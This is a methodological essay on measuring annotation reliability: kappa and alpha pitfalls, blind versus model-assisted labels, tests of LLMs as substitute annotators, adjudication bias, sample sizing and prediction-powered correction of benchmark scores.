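Across all pairs, both experts said "incorrect" in 11 of 2,492 comparisons and disagreed in 184. Agreement on "correct" was therefore 96%, but agreement on "incorrect" was only 22 / (22 + 184) = 11%. If each expert had rejected the same number of items at random, raw agreement would still have been about 92%.

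Averaging the kappas hides a difference between the pairs of experts. The first expert also rejected 11 of the 17 items the third rejected, despite rejecting only 9% of the items they both reviewed, so these two were probably noticing some of the same faults. Nobody else rejected any of the items the second expert rejected. The model's error rate could be around 10% if the first expert was right, or below 1% if the second was.

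Ríos-García and colleagues also report that the experts agreed with the model more often (95.7%) than with each other (92.6%), and treat this as a sign that the model performed as well as a human expert. But the comparison favours the model when the experts disagree about which of its labels are wrong. If two experts each reject 4% of the labels and never the same ones, each agrees with the model 96% of the time, but they agree with each other only 92% of the time. If they reject the same 4%, they agree with each other 100% of the time.

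The verdicts also appear to cover only the labels and links that Claude produced, not any it missed. This matters because the study's main finding, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of records, is based on evidence with no link to a later step. Claude was instructed to omit a link if it was uncertain. A missing link could make an agent appear to have ignored evidence, and the experts would have had nothing to mark as incorrect.

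### Similar verdicts with a kappa of 0.835

Kappa can be high for almost the same pattern of verdicts if it is calculated differently. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label online comments for eight kinds of faulty reasoning, such as generalising from a few cases. Two annotators checked about 50 of the model's labels for each kind.

The researchers converted each verdict into a yes or no label before calculating kappa. They recorded the model's label if the annotator accepted it and the opposite label if the annotator rejected it. Kappa between the two resulting sets of labels was 0.835.

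The published percentages imply the following verdicts:

| | Second annotator accepts | Second annotator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator accepts | 363 | 14 |
| First annotator rejects | 19 | 2 |

The two annotators made the same decision on 365 of 398 labels, or 91.7%. But one rejected 21 labels and the other rejected 16, and they had only two rejections in common. Kappa for the decisions themselves would be about 0.07, almost the same as in the previous study.

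The conversion raises κ because the model's yes and no labels were about equally common in this sample. Chance agreement drops from 0.91 for the verdicts to about 0.50 for the converted labels, and κ becomes roughly 2 × 0.917 − 1 = 0.83, the same as PABAK for the verdicts. κ would still have been about 0.82 if the annotators had rejected 21 and 16 labels at random, and it would have been 1 if both had accepted everything without reading it.

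The κ of 0.835 measures how similar the two final sets of labels are, but it does not show that the annotators would have reached similar labels without the model. For one kind of faulty reasoning, replacing a hard question with an easier one, κ was 1.000 because both annotators accepted all 50 labels. The labels may have been right, or both annotators may have missed the errors.

The lowest kappa, 0.757, was for reasoning driven by emotion. Jaidka and Ahmed explain that the annotators were more willing than the model to treat emotional comments as biased. But the first annotator rejected seven of the 49 labels and the second rejected only one, so the explanation fits one annotator much better than the other.

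The researchers had used the annotators' comments on an earlier round to improve the model's instructions, and they ran the final test on the same sample. They therefore describe the model's accuracy, 94.7% against one annotator and 96.0% against the other, as an upper bound.

### Two people without draft labels

A lower kappa can be stronger evidence of reliability if the annotators worked without a draft. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* tested whether altering the internal activity of Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, would stop it from repeating a false statement. Two people judged whether 25 answers had been corrected. The answers were mixed with others from a control condition, and neither person knew which were which or how an automatic check had classified them.

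The two annotators found a correction in 13 and 11 of the 25 answers, respectively, and agreed on 21, so both saw a correction in 10 answers and neither saw one in 11. Chance agreement is (13 × 11 + 12 × 14) / 25² = 0.498, so κ = (0.84 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.68. This matches the published value, which the researchers calculated before the annotators settled their differences.

In an earlier round, a language model was the second annotator and kappa was 0.76. The researchers suggest that the model agreed with a person more often than two people agreed with each other. But with evenly divided labels, agreement on 22 of 25 answers would give a kappa of 0.76. If both kappas cover the same 25 answers, they may differ because of a single answer.

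On the original five-level scale, kappa was 0.42 with the model and either 0.45 or 0.54 with two people, as different parts of the paper give different values. The intended value is more likely 0.54, since it appears repeatedly, including in the abstract and next to the raw agreement of 68%. The published figures do not include the full table needed to check it.

Neither value shows that the replacement improved agreement. With only 25 answers, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.3.

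### Did the LAMUS annotators see the model's labels?

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) used Llama 3 70B to label 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions by their role in the argument, such as fact, rule or conclusion. Two experts then labelled 600 of these sentences, 100 for each of the six labels the model had assigned. The experts agreed on 87.3%, with a κ of 0.85, which *LAMUS* calls "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

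This kappa measures the two experts' agreement with each other, not their agreement with the model. One expert matched the model's labels on 90.5% of sentences and the other on 87.8%, an average of 89.2%. No label dominates the sample, so the low-kappa problem does not arise. But the labels are unevenly distributed in the full corpus, and the researchers do not report accuracy for each label, so the average may not hold there.

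The paper does not say whether the experts could see the model's labels. It says they worked "independently without discussion", which rules out consulting each other but not seeing the same model labels. It calls the exercise "human verification", which could mean either blind labelling or checking existing labels.

The experts disagreed with the model on 57 and 73 sentences, but with each other on only 76. They must therefore have both disagreed with the model on at least 27 of the same sentences, compared with about seven if their disagreements with it were unrelated. Unlike the reviewers in the two studies with kappas near 0.07 on the verdicts, these experts often questioned the same labels. That suggests they were reading the sentences, but they could have done so with or without a draft in view.

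A comparison with the project's other dataset is also inconclusive. On sentences from Texas criminal cases, the best model reached 76% accuracy with instructions alone and 85% after further training. The experts agreed with Llama 3 70B on a higher share of the Supreme Court sentences, 89.2%, even though the Texas set contained far more facts, the role that was easiest for another model in the study. The agreement could be higher because the experts saw the model's labels, or because Llama 3 70B is much larger and more capable than the Llama model tested on the Texas sentences.

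It is unclear how many of the Texas labels were wrong. GPT-4 flagged 1,058 of the 4,042 labels as possible errors, and human reviewers changed 273 of them. Wang and colleagues estimate that 785 labels, or 19.4%, had been wrong, including errors found in other checks. But 785 is also the number of flagged labels that the reviewers judged correct (1,058 − 273). If Wang and colleagues used that number by mistake, the confirmed errors amount to 6.8% of the labels.

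If the experts worked blind, a kappa of 0.85 is good evidence that people can apply the six labels consistently. If they saw the model's labels, their blind kappa could have been lower. Under the copying model, if the draft labels were as accurate as the experts' own, copying 60% of the time would raise a blind kappa of 0.77 to 0.85, and copying 80% of the time would raise a blind kappa of 0.58 to 0.85.

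## Testing whether a model can serve as one more annotator

The two *LAMUS* experts agreed with Llama 3 70B slightly more often than with each other. Researchers often use results like this to argue that a model can do an annotator's job. No model could match every person, because people disagree, but if a model differs from people no more than they differ from one another, adding its labels should be like adding another person's.

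This argument is attractive because it needs no gold labels. But it holds only if both comparisons cover the same items, the people haven't seen the model's answers, and their agreement with each other comes from whatever the benchmark is meant to measure.

### A comparison on different items

*Auto-Features* used this argument to justify letting a model label car adverts on its own. In each task, an annotator saw a phrase from an advert, such as "heated seats", with about 16 features from the manufacturer's catalogue, and selected every feature the phrase referred to. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did the same tasks.

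| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks compared | 108 | 1,301 |
| Identical selections | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| κ (95% interval) | 0.641 (0.549–0.725) | 0.682 (0.653–0.708) |

The model seems to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but the columns cover different samples because two people had done the same task in only 108 cases. The researchers therefore claim only that the model is "as reliable as an additional human annotator".

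Even that claim assumes the two samples are equally hard. The model and a person made identical selections on 82% of tasks with no matching feature but on 14% of those with four or more, so a different mix of tasks could reverse the order of the two pairs. The model later labelled all 5,440 records from the project, which should include the 108 tasks, so the researchers could have compared both pairs on the same items.

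In the stage the project calls "link verification", people chose a feature from a list rather than approving a link that a model had proposed. However, the labels were not completely blind, because an earlier Gemini model had found most of the phrases, which people then corrected, and its grouping of the catalogue helped determine which features were listed and in what order. If the right feature was missing from a list, neither the people nor the model being tested could select it, so they could all agree on the same mistake.

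The researchers had also adjusted the model's instructions to match human answers on the same 1,301 records, which would raise its agreement with people. But the annotators could discuss difficult cases, which would raise their agreement with each other.

The model then linked another 9,627 phrases alone, choosing from lists that averaged 93 features instead of 16, so the kappa of 0.682 does not measure how well it did this harder task. A smaller model trained on Gemini's labels had an F1 of 68.4% on adverts labelled by Gemini and 55.2% on those labelled by people. The two sets contained different adverts, and human mistakes caused about a third of the disagreements that the researchers audited, so the gap does not directly measure Gemini's errors.

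### Matching people who disagree

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people and models on the same items. They took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all PhD students, each labelled every text independently, without training or discussion. Thirteen models followed the same written instructions.

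| Average Krippendorff's α | Between people | Between people and each model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The last column leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B. In the less reliable half, all the other models agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. But this is a low standard. When the three researchers judged whether speeches used emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02, which means they agreed no more than they would have by chance. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders would probably have agreed more.

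A model can match people while measuring the wrong thing. In an invented example, annotators judge whether speeches are emotional. Half of the speeches are emotional and half mention war, but the two are unrelated. Each annotator judges the emotion correctly on 40% of speeches, goes by whether the speech mentions war on another 30%, and guesses on the rest. Each does this independently, so two annotators agree on 62.5% of speeches, for a κ of 0.25.

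A model that only checks for mentions of war agrees with each person on 65% of speeches (κ = 0.30). This is higher than the agreement between people, but the model labels only half the speeches correctly, compared with 70% for a person.

Higher human agreement offers some protection. In this example, the war-spotting model could not match a human κ above 0.5 unless people themselves relied on war more often than on emotion. But people can share a mistaken standard. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who count students as engaged only if they raise their hands. A model with the same definition would agree with them and overlook the same quietly engaged students.

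Nakamura and colleagues also found that the same texts are hard for models and people. In the more reliable studies, models matched a person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than from model errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the pattern does not show that a model is measuring the right thing, because the war-spotting model would also produce it. That model would match a person on 69% of speeches when two others agreed and on 59% when they disagreed.

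Low agreement between people can be a reason to improve the instructions before testing any model. For one question, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the rise may have come from practice, because the same three people wrote the new rules and had already labelled the texts. Several models then reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with people, a more meaningful match than one at 0.27.

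### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas does not show how much of the difference is due to chance or how much worse than a person a model may be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure with a pass mark:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people gave the model's label and how many gave the left-out person's label.
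3. The model gets a point if it matches at least as many people as the left-out person does. The person gets a point on the same terms, so a tie gives both a point.
4. The researcher subtracts a margin, ε, from the person's share of points because human labels cost more. The model "wins" if its share is significantly above the result.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

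Suppose that, on 100 items, the left-out person matches the others better on 15, the model matches them better on 10, and they tie on 75. A tie gives each a point, so the person scores 90 and the model 85. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The expert margin takes 20 points off the person's score, so the model has to beat 70, and its lead is significant (p ≈ 0.002). With the crowdworker margin it has to beat 80, and its lead is not significant (p ≈ 0.16).

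A model can therefore "win" while matching people less well than the person it would replace. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05.

With the recommended margins and simple prompts, at least one of six models passed on eight of the ten datasets. But an overall result can hide differences between labels. On images of skin lesions, the models passed for colour but struggled with shape, so each kind of label needs its own test.

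The test measures how closely a model agrees with the other annotators, not whether its labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority label. If most people are wrong about an item, a model that is right loses points. In the emissions experiment, 69% of people accepted a figure that broke a labelling rule, so a model that rejected it would usually have done worse on that item than a person who made the common mistake.

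A very common label can also help a poor model pass. In a dataset of news summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, the only model that gave top scores nearly as often, did far better than the others on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when one label dominates.

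### Replacing one label in a panel

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many items, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this hundreds of times on random resamples of the items. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than a given margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

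The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − α). If alpha between people is 0.60, replacing a person's label with the model's can lower it by up to 0.04. Because the model takes part in two of the three pairs in each mixed panel, its own alpha with a person can be as low as 0.54, before any allowance for chance, if it uses each label about as often as people do. The test is a more careful version of the original argument, with both comparisons made on the same items.

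The margin grows as people agree less, so a useless model can pass if people barely agree. A model that labels at random cuts a panel's alpha by about two thirds. That is a fall of 0.40 from a human alpha of 0.60, ten times the margin, but a fall of only 0.03 from an alpha of 0.05, where the margin is 0.095. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random models never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. The researchers recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which would rule out the emotive rhetoric question.

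They also simulated biases shared by people and models. Each item had one tempting wrong label, and annotators who made an error chose it at least half the time. The next table shows how often models passed, depending on whether they made more or fewer errors than people.

| Who had the bias | Less accurate models that passed | More accurate models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| People and the model | 2% | 100% |
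| People only | 2% | 91% |

Models that did not share the people's bias passed the alternative annotator test slightly less often, even though they were more accurate. The test was less reliable when only the people had the bias, and it passed 18% of the less accurate models.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators, and these results do not show otherwise. In the simulation, people and models favoured the same wrong label, but each made errors on a separate random selection of items, and the right label remained the most likely answer to every item. The simulation therefore included no items that mislead most people, where a model would gain by making the same mistake.

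The test worked well on an image dataset where people were right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues applied it to 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the other 36 did. People rarely misread these images, so this result is weak evidence of how well the test works on harder tasks.

A model can pass one test and fail the other. The two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of the 94 cases where both could be used. On a dataset of ironic texts, where alpha between human annotators was only 0.20, nine of 11 models passed the new test and none passed the old one.

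### Why the human labels must be blind

All these comparisons break down if people saw the model's labels before choosing their own. Take the earlier example in which annotators are right 80% of the time when working alone, the model is right 60% of the time, and each annotator copies the model on 60% of items. Copying changes every result in the model's favour:

| | Blind labels | Assisted labels |
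|---|---|---|
| κ between two people | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| κ between a person and the model | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Model's lead over a left-out person, with three people | −12 points | +9 points |
| Panel's α after the model replaces a person | falls from 0.36 to 0.20 | rises from 0.48 to 0.59 |

With blind labels, the model is clearly a worse annotator than the people. With assisted labels, it seems better than they are, and it would pass the alternative annotator test without any margin if there were enough items. (With the 0.2 margin for experts and a few hundred items, it would probably pass on the blind labels too, despite making twice as many errors as a person.)

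The model gains more than the people do because a person who copies it always matches it, whereas two people are certain to match through copying only if both copy the same item. If a is the copying rate, then

κ(person and model, assisted) = a + (1 − a) κ(person and model, blind).

Agreement between people rises with a², which is smaller than a. Even labels chosen by coin flip would have a κ of 0.60 with each person in this example, compared with 0.42 between two people. Ríos-García and colleagues reported that experts agreed with Claude more often than with each other, but those experts had been checking Claude's labels.

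Hiding the model's labels from annotators may not remove all of its influence on them. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped draft the instructions that people followed and was also one of the 13 models tested, so people could have agreed with it partly because they were using its wording. The researchers checked the drafts against the original articles, and their main findings held when they repeated the comparison with the original, more detailed instructions from three papers.

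Builders who have only assisted labels would need to collect blind labels for a sample of items before using any of these tests.

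## Blind re-annotation, adjudication and correction of scores

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) collected blind labels to check a panel of model judges. Their benchmark tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. Each of its 1,249 items is a record of a task that stops at a risky point, where the tested model must give its next thought and action. In one item, a user wants a computer to shut down at midnight, but the computer turns out to be a monitor in an intensive care unit.

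The judges rate how far the thought in each response recognises the risk, on a four-level scale. They also sort the action into one of six types, such as asking for confirmation or refusing, and decide whether the action is safe.

### How the annotators worked

Shang and colleagues sampled 251 responses, each for one of the three questions. Six annotators first agreed on how to read the definitions, and three of them then labelled each response separately, without seeing the judges' labels. Reviewers settled the cases that remained unresolved. The researchers stored these final labels apart from the original ones, so the adjudication did not change the agreement figures:

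| Question | Items | All three agreed | Two agreed | All differed | Raw agreement | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk recognised | 82 | 41 | 34 | 7 | 63.8% | 0.51 |
| Type of action | 77 | 54 | 19 | 4 | 78.4% | 0.73 |
| Safe or unsafe | 84 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| All questions | 243 | 165 | 67 | 11 | 77.1% | 0.74 |

The alpha in the last row is too high. Shang and colleagues note that it exceeds Krippendorff's 0.667 boundary for tentative conclusions, but pooling the questions lowers estimated chance agreement to about 11%. This happens because the pooled calculation treats "unsafe" and "refusal" as competing labels for the same item, although annotators never chose between them. With chance agreement calculated separately for each question, the overall alpha would be about 0.65. The values for single questions do not have this problem, and the main findings rely on the two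 questions with higher agreement.

The table leaves out eight items that the researchers dropped. Four came from scenarios with no clear request, and the researchers removed these and similar scenarios from the benchmark. The other four had more than one defensible label. As with the texts dropped from BabelSafe, leaving these items out makes agreement look slightly better. Seven of the eight concerned the type of action. If all three annotators had differed on each of those seven, raw agreement for that question would have been 72% instead of 78%.

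Builders can also keep ambiguous items and all their labels. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* publishes five human labels for each item and accepts a model's answer if at least two of the five people gave it, so an item can have two acceptable answers.

On safety, the majority label of five judges matched the human label on 78.6% of items, so the judges agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The judges also had a model-written explanation of each scenario's risk, which Shang and colleagues do not list among what annotators saw. If annotators saw it, a model may still have influenced their labels, and if they didn't, the difference in information may explain some of the disagreement.

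### What "blind" can mean

Researchers also call labels blind when annotators have seen an existing label. For one check in his study of image benchmarks, Guo showed an annotator each image with its benchmark label and asked whether the label was correct. He calls the answers blind labels, but the check is dependent verification, which tends to miss errors.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses both blind annotation and review of a model's labels. At some stages, two annotators worked without seeing the model judge's output. At another, they reviewed the judge's labelling of each sentence and marked it correct or incorrect. Agreement from the review stage is not comparable with agreement from the blind stages.

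*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) describes a larger audit for a benchmark of how well models assess their own limits. Five raters labelled 600 "blinded" items, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them. Fleiss's kappa was 0.851, and Cohen's kappa for the ten pairs of raters ranged from 0.765 to 0.916. These values are strong evidence of reliability if the raters saw neither the automated labels nor each other's.

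### Why kappa comes before adjudication

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, recommend an order of work for experts whose labels will be used to check model judges. They developed it at Thomson Reuters, a company that supplies legal and tax information:

1. The experts separately label a small batch chosen to include difficult cases, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines.
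2. They separately label the full set.
3. The researchers calculate agreement.
4. The experts reconsider only the disputed items, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock.
5. The reconciled labels become the gold labels.

Agreement has to be calculated before the experts reconsider disputed items because, as in the FDA's example, settling disputes can only raise it. Once every dispute is settled, kappa is 1, even if one expert gave in every time.

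Comparing annotators with the final gold label is also misleading, because each annotator helped choose it. On the safety question in *AURA-Eval*, two annotators agreed on 88.9% of items, but the average annotator matched the majority label on 94.4%.

The Thomson workflow does not catch mistakes both experts made, because only disputed items go back to them. Its neutral expert keeps a deadlock from going to "whoever argues longer", but that expert needs to be as blind as the annotators were. An adjudicator who sees the model's label can bring the model's influence back into the gold labels.

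Suppose that two annotators, a model and a rival model are each right 80% of the time on two equally common labels, with independent errors. The annotators work blind and disagree on 32% of items. An adjudicator who is also right 80% of the time settles these items alone, or sees the first model's label and accepts it:

| | Adjudicator decides alone | Adjudicator accepts the model's label |
|---|---|---|
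| κ between annotators | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of gold labels | 90% | 90% |
| Score of the model | 74% | 84% |
| Score of the rival | 74% | 74% |

The model gains ten points over an equally good rival, although kappa and the accuracy of the gold labels are unchanged. Kappa therefore does not measure bias that enters during adjudication, even when the annotation is completely blind.

Shang and colleagues do not say whether their reviewers could see the judges' labels. If the reviewers handled only three-way splits, any influence was small, because the annotators split three ways on 11 of the 243 items and on none of the safety items.

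Good records let other researchers check for such problems. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising, the log contains both original labels, the annotators' confidence, the senior validator's decision and the final label for each disputed comment. Anyone with the log can see how often validators sided with each annotator. A log should also record any model label the adjudicator saw.

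### How large a blind sample needs to be

For two annotators, the approximate 95% margin of error for kappa is

1.96 × √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ),

where n is the number of items. With raw agreement of 0.85 and chance agreement of 0.50, kappa is 0.70, with these margins:

| Items | Margin | Range for κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.20 | 0.50–0.90 |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 0.60–0.80 |
| 800 | ±0.05 | 0.65–0.75 |

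In *RideWay* (2026), two blinded annotators compared 23 pairs of agent runs to decide which run in each pair was more efficient, and their kappa was 0.658. The margin of error is about ±0.27, so the true value could be anywhere from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving that margin would take four times as many pairs.

The margin is smaller when agreement is nearly complete, but a judge can still be unreliable on one label when kappa is high. For *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a person and a model judge separately decided whether 100 pieces of model-written text mentioned a misleading cue. Kappa was 0.94, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.00. The two disagreed three times, and each time the judge found a mention that the person did not. All three disagreements came from the same condition, in which the person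 had found 14 texts with no mention. With 3 errors in 14, the judge's error rate on such texts could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%.

The cost of blind re-annotation depends heavily on the task. The 52,500 labels in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* cost $4,078, or about 8 cents each, so two blind labels for each of 200 similar items would cost about $30. Tasks that require people to read whole research papers cost far more.

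### Which items to include

A blind sample needs to include items that everyone approved, since shared mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed there. For *CausalVerify* (2026), four language models voted on which type of statistical method each of 259 research papers had used. One person then labelled 30 of the papers without seeing the votes. The models had reached a consensus on 25 of these, and the person agreed with it on 18. The seven disagreements give a sense of how many accepted labels may be open to dispute, although the person could have been wrong about some of them.

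Unanimous labels are usually more reliable, but a small sample is not enough to show that their error rate is low. On the safety question in *AURA-Eval*, people upheld 37 of the 38 labels on which all five judges agreed, yet the error rate for such labels could still be as high as 14%. Even if people checked 100 labels and found no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A random sample contains too few rare labels to test them. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, instead used the automated judge's labels to choose a sample in which both answers to each question appeared. Four experts then relabelled it blind. Rare labels can be tested this way, but the sample's mix of labels differs from the benchmark's.

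To describe the whole benchmark, researchers have to weight the results. Suppose that a benchmark has 10,000 conversations and that the assisted labels call 200 of them harmful. A random sample of 200 would include about four of these. The builders instead draw 100 conversations labelled harmful and 100 labelled harmless. Blind annotators find harm in 80 of the "harmful" conversations and 3 of the "harmless" ones. Each sampled "harmful" conversation represents 2 in the benchmark, and each "harmless" one represents 98:

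| | Sample as drawn | Weighted to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by blind label | 41.5% | 4.5% |
| Raw agreement of blind and assisted labels | 88.5% | 96.7% |
| κ | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The weighted estimate is 454 harmful conversations, of which the assisted labels missed 294. But the 294 comes from only three sampled conversations, so the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 830. The builders would do better to use more of their blind labels on the "harmless" group.

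The *AURA-Eval* sample needs weighting too, because Shang and colleagues chose it to include both clear and disputed cases. The judges matched people on 97% of the safety items on which they were unanimous, but on only 63% of the others. Overall agreement was 78.6% in this sample, where 45% of items were unanimous. If 80% of the benchmark's items were unanimous, overall agreement would be about 90%.

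### How a blind sample corrects a score

A blind random sample can also correct a model's benchmark score. Suppose that a model scores 79% on all the assisted labels. On a random sample of 200 items, it scores 78% by the assisted labels but only 60% by blind labels. The assisted labels therefore raised its score on the sample by 18 points, and the correction subtracts the same amount from the full score:

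corrected score = score on all assisted labels + (blind score on sample − assisted score on sample)

= 79% + (60% − 78%) = 61%.

The corrected score is 61% rather than 60% because, by the assisted labels, the sampled items were slightly harder than average.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. It combines many model predictions with a small set of trusted labels, and also works for quantities other than averages. For an average, it is the same calculation as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

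The method helps more when the assisted labels are better. Suppose that in the example, blind labels change 44 of the model's 200 answers from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If the benchmark has 5,000 items, the corrected score has a margin of about ±6.7 points. Using only the blind sample would give ±6.8, so the assisted labels add almost nothing. If the blind labels changed only 12 results, 10 of them from right to wrong, the margin would be about ±3.5 points. Without the assisted labels, that margin would take nearly 600 blind labels.

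The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The sample is random, or the builders know each item's chance of selection and weight the results.
- Nobody has used the sample's blind labels to improve the assisted ones. Otherwise the sample would have better assisted labels than the rest of the benchmark, and the correction would be too small.
- The items are independent. The 1,249 items in *AURA-Eval* come from only 157 original records, so Shang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their main comparison by resampling records instead of items.
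- The blind labels are right.

The last assumption is rarely true. If the blind labels contain errors, the method estimates how the model would score if the whole benchmark had blind labels, which may differ from how often the model is right. For example, if there are two labels and the blind annotators are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's, a model that scores 61% is right about 68% of the time. If the model and the annotators make the same mistakes, the corrected score could be too high instead.

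Guo shows how to adjust for errors by the people or models doing the checking. He gave the annotator some images whose labels were known to be right or wrong, much like planted errors, and used the results to correct the estimated share of wrong labels. He made a similar adjustment for model judges:

share of wrong labels = (q − f) / (t − f)

Here q is the share of all labels that the checker flags as wrong, t is the share of wrong labels it flags, and f is the share of correct labels it flags. If a checker flags 20% of all labels, including 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, the formula estimates that 12.5% of labels are wrong. The estimate is unreliable when t and f are close. In one of Guo's tests, the model judges caught only 1 of 14 wrong labels and t − f was 0.06, so a change of one percentage point in q would move the estimate by about 17 points.

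In a separate audit of 420 items, Wang found that human and automated labels agreed on 89.8%. He attributes 40 of the disagreements to software that failed to extract the model's answer, and counts only one item (0.24%) as a genuine labelling error. But a failed extraction can change a score as much as a misjudged answer, so correcting a score means counting every wrong label, whatever its cause.

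The correction can be large and can vary with the source of the original labels. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested how often a model answers as if it could see the right image when the image is blank or wrong. The rate was 45% according to one model judge and 74% according to another, but 39% according to people who had not seen the judges' verdicts. Researchers also need to calculate the correction separately for each tested model, because seeing one model's drafts will often have led annotators to raise that model's score more than the others'.

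### How often papers report agreement and quality control

Many papers do not report enough to show whether their labels are reliable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025. About 60% of the tasks had no reported measure of agreement, though some of these had only one annotator and so no agreement to measure. The share with a reported measure rose from 34% in 2018–2021 to 42% in 2022–2025.

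Reporting of quality control was also patchy:

| Practice | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A method for resolving disagreements | 24% |
| Removal of poor annotations or annotators | 25% |
| Annotator training | 19% |
| Published guidelines | 34% |

Some of the remaining 76% of tasks may not have needed a way to resolve disagreements, because the researchers averaged the labels or kept them all. Papers that created datasets generally reported more than papers in which people evaluated a model's output. Researchers may have taken steps that they did not report. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts.

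A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details from the papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested it on 72 tasks that people had also coded, at a cost of about €6,300 in staff time. The model matched the adjudicated human labels 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other (79.2%). It matched the individual labels from before adjudication only 74.8% of the time, though alpha was almost the same in both comparisons. The model's slight lead in raw agreement therefore depended on comparing it with labels that people had already corrected.

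Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded 26 details about each task, from annotators' pay to their political orientation, but not whether the annotators had seen a model's output. Their figures therefore cannot show how many published kappas come from blind labels.
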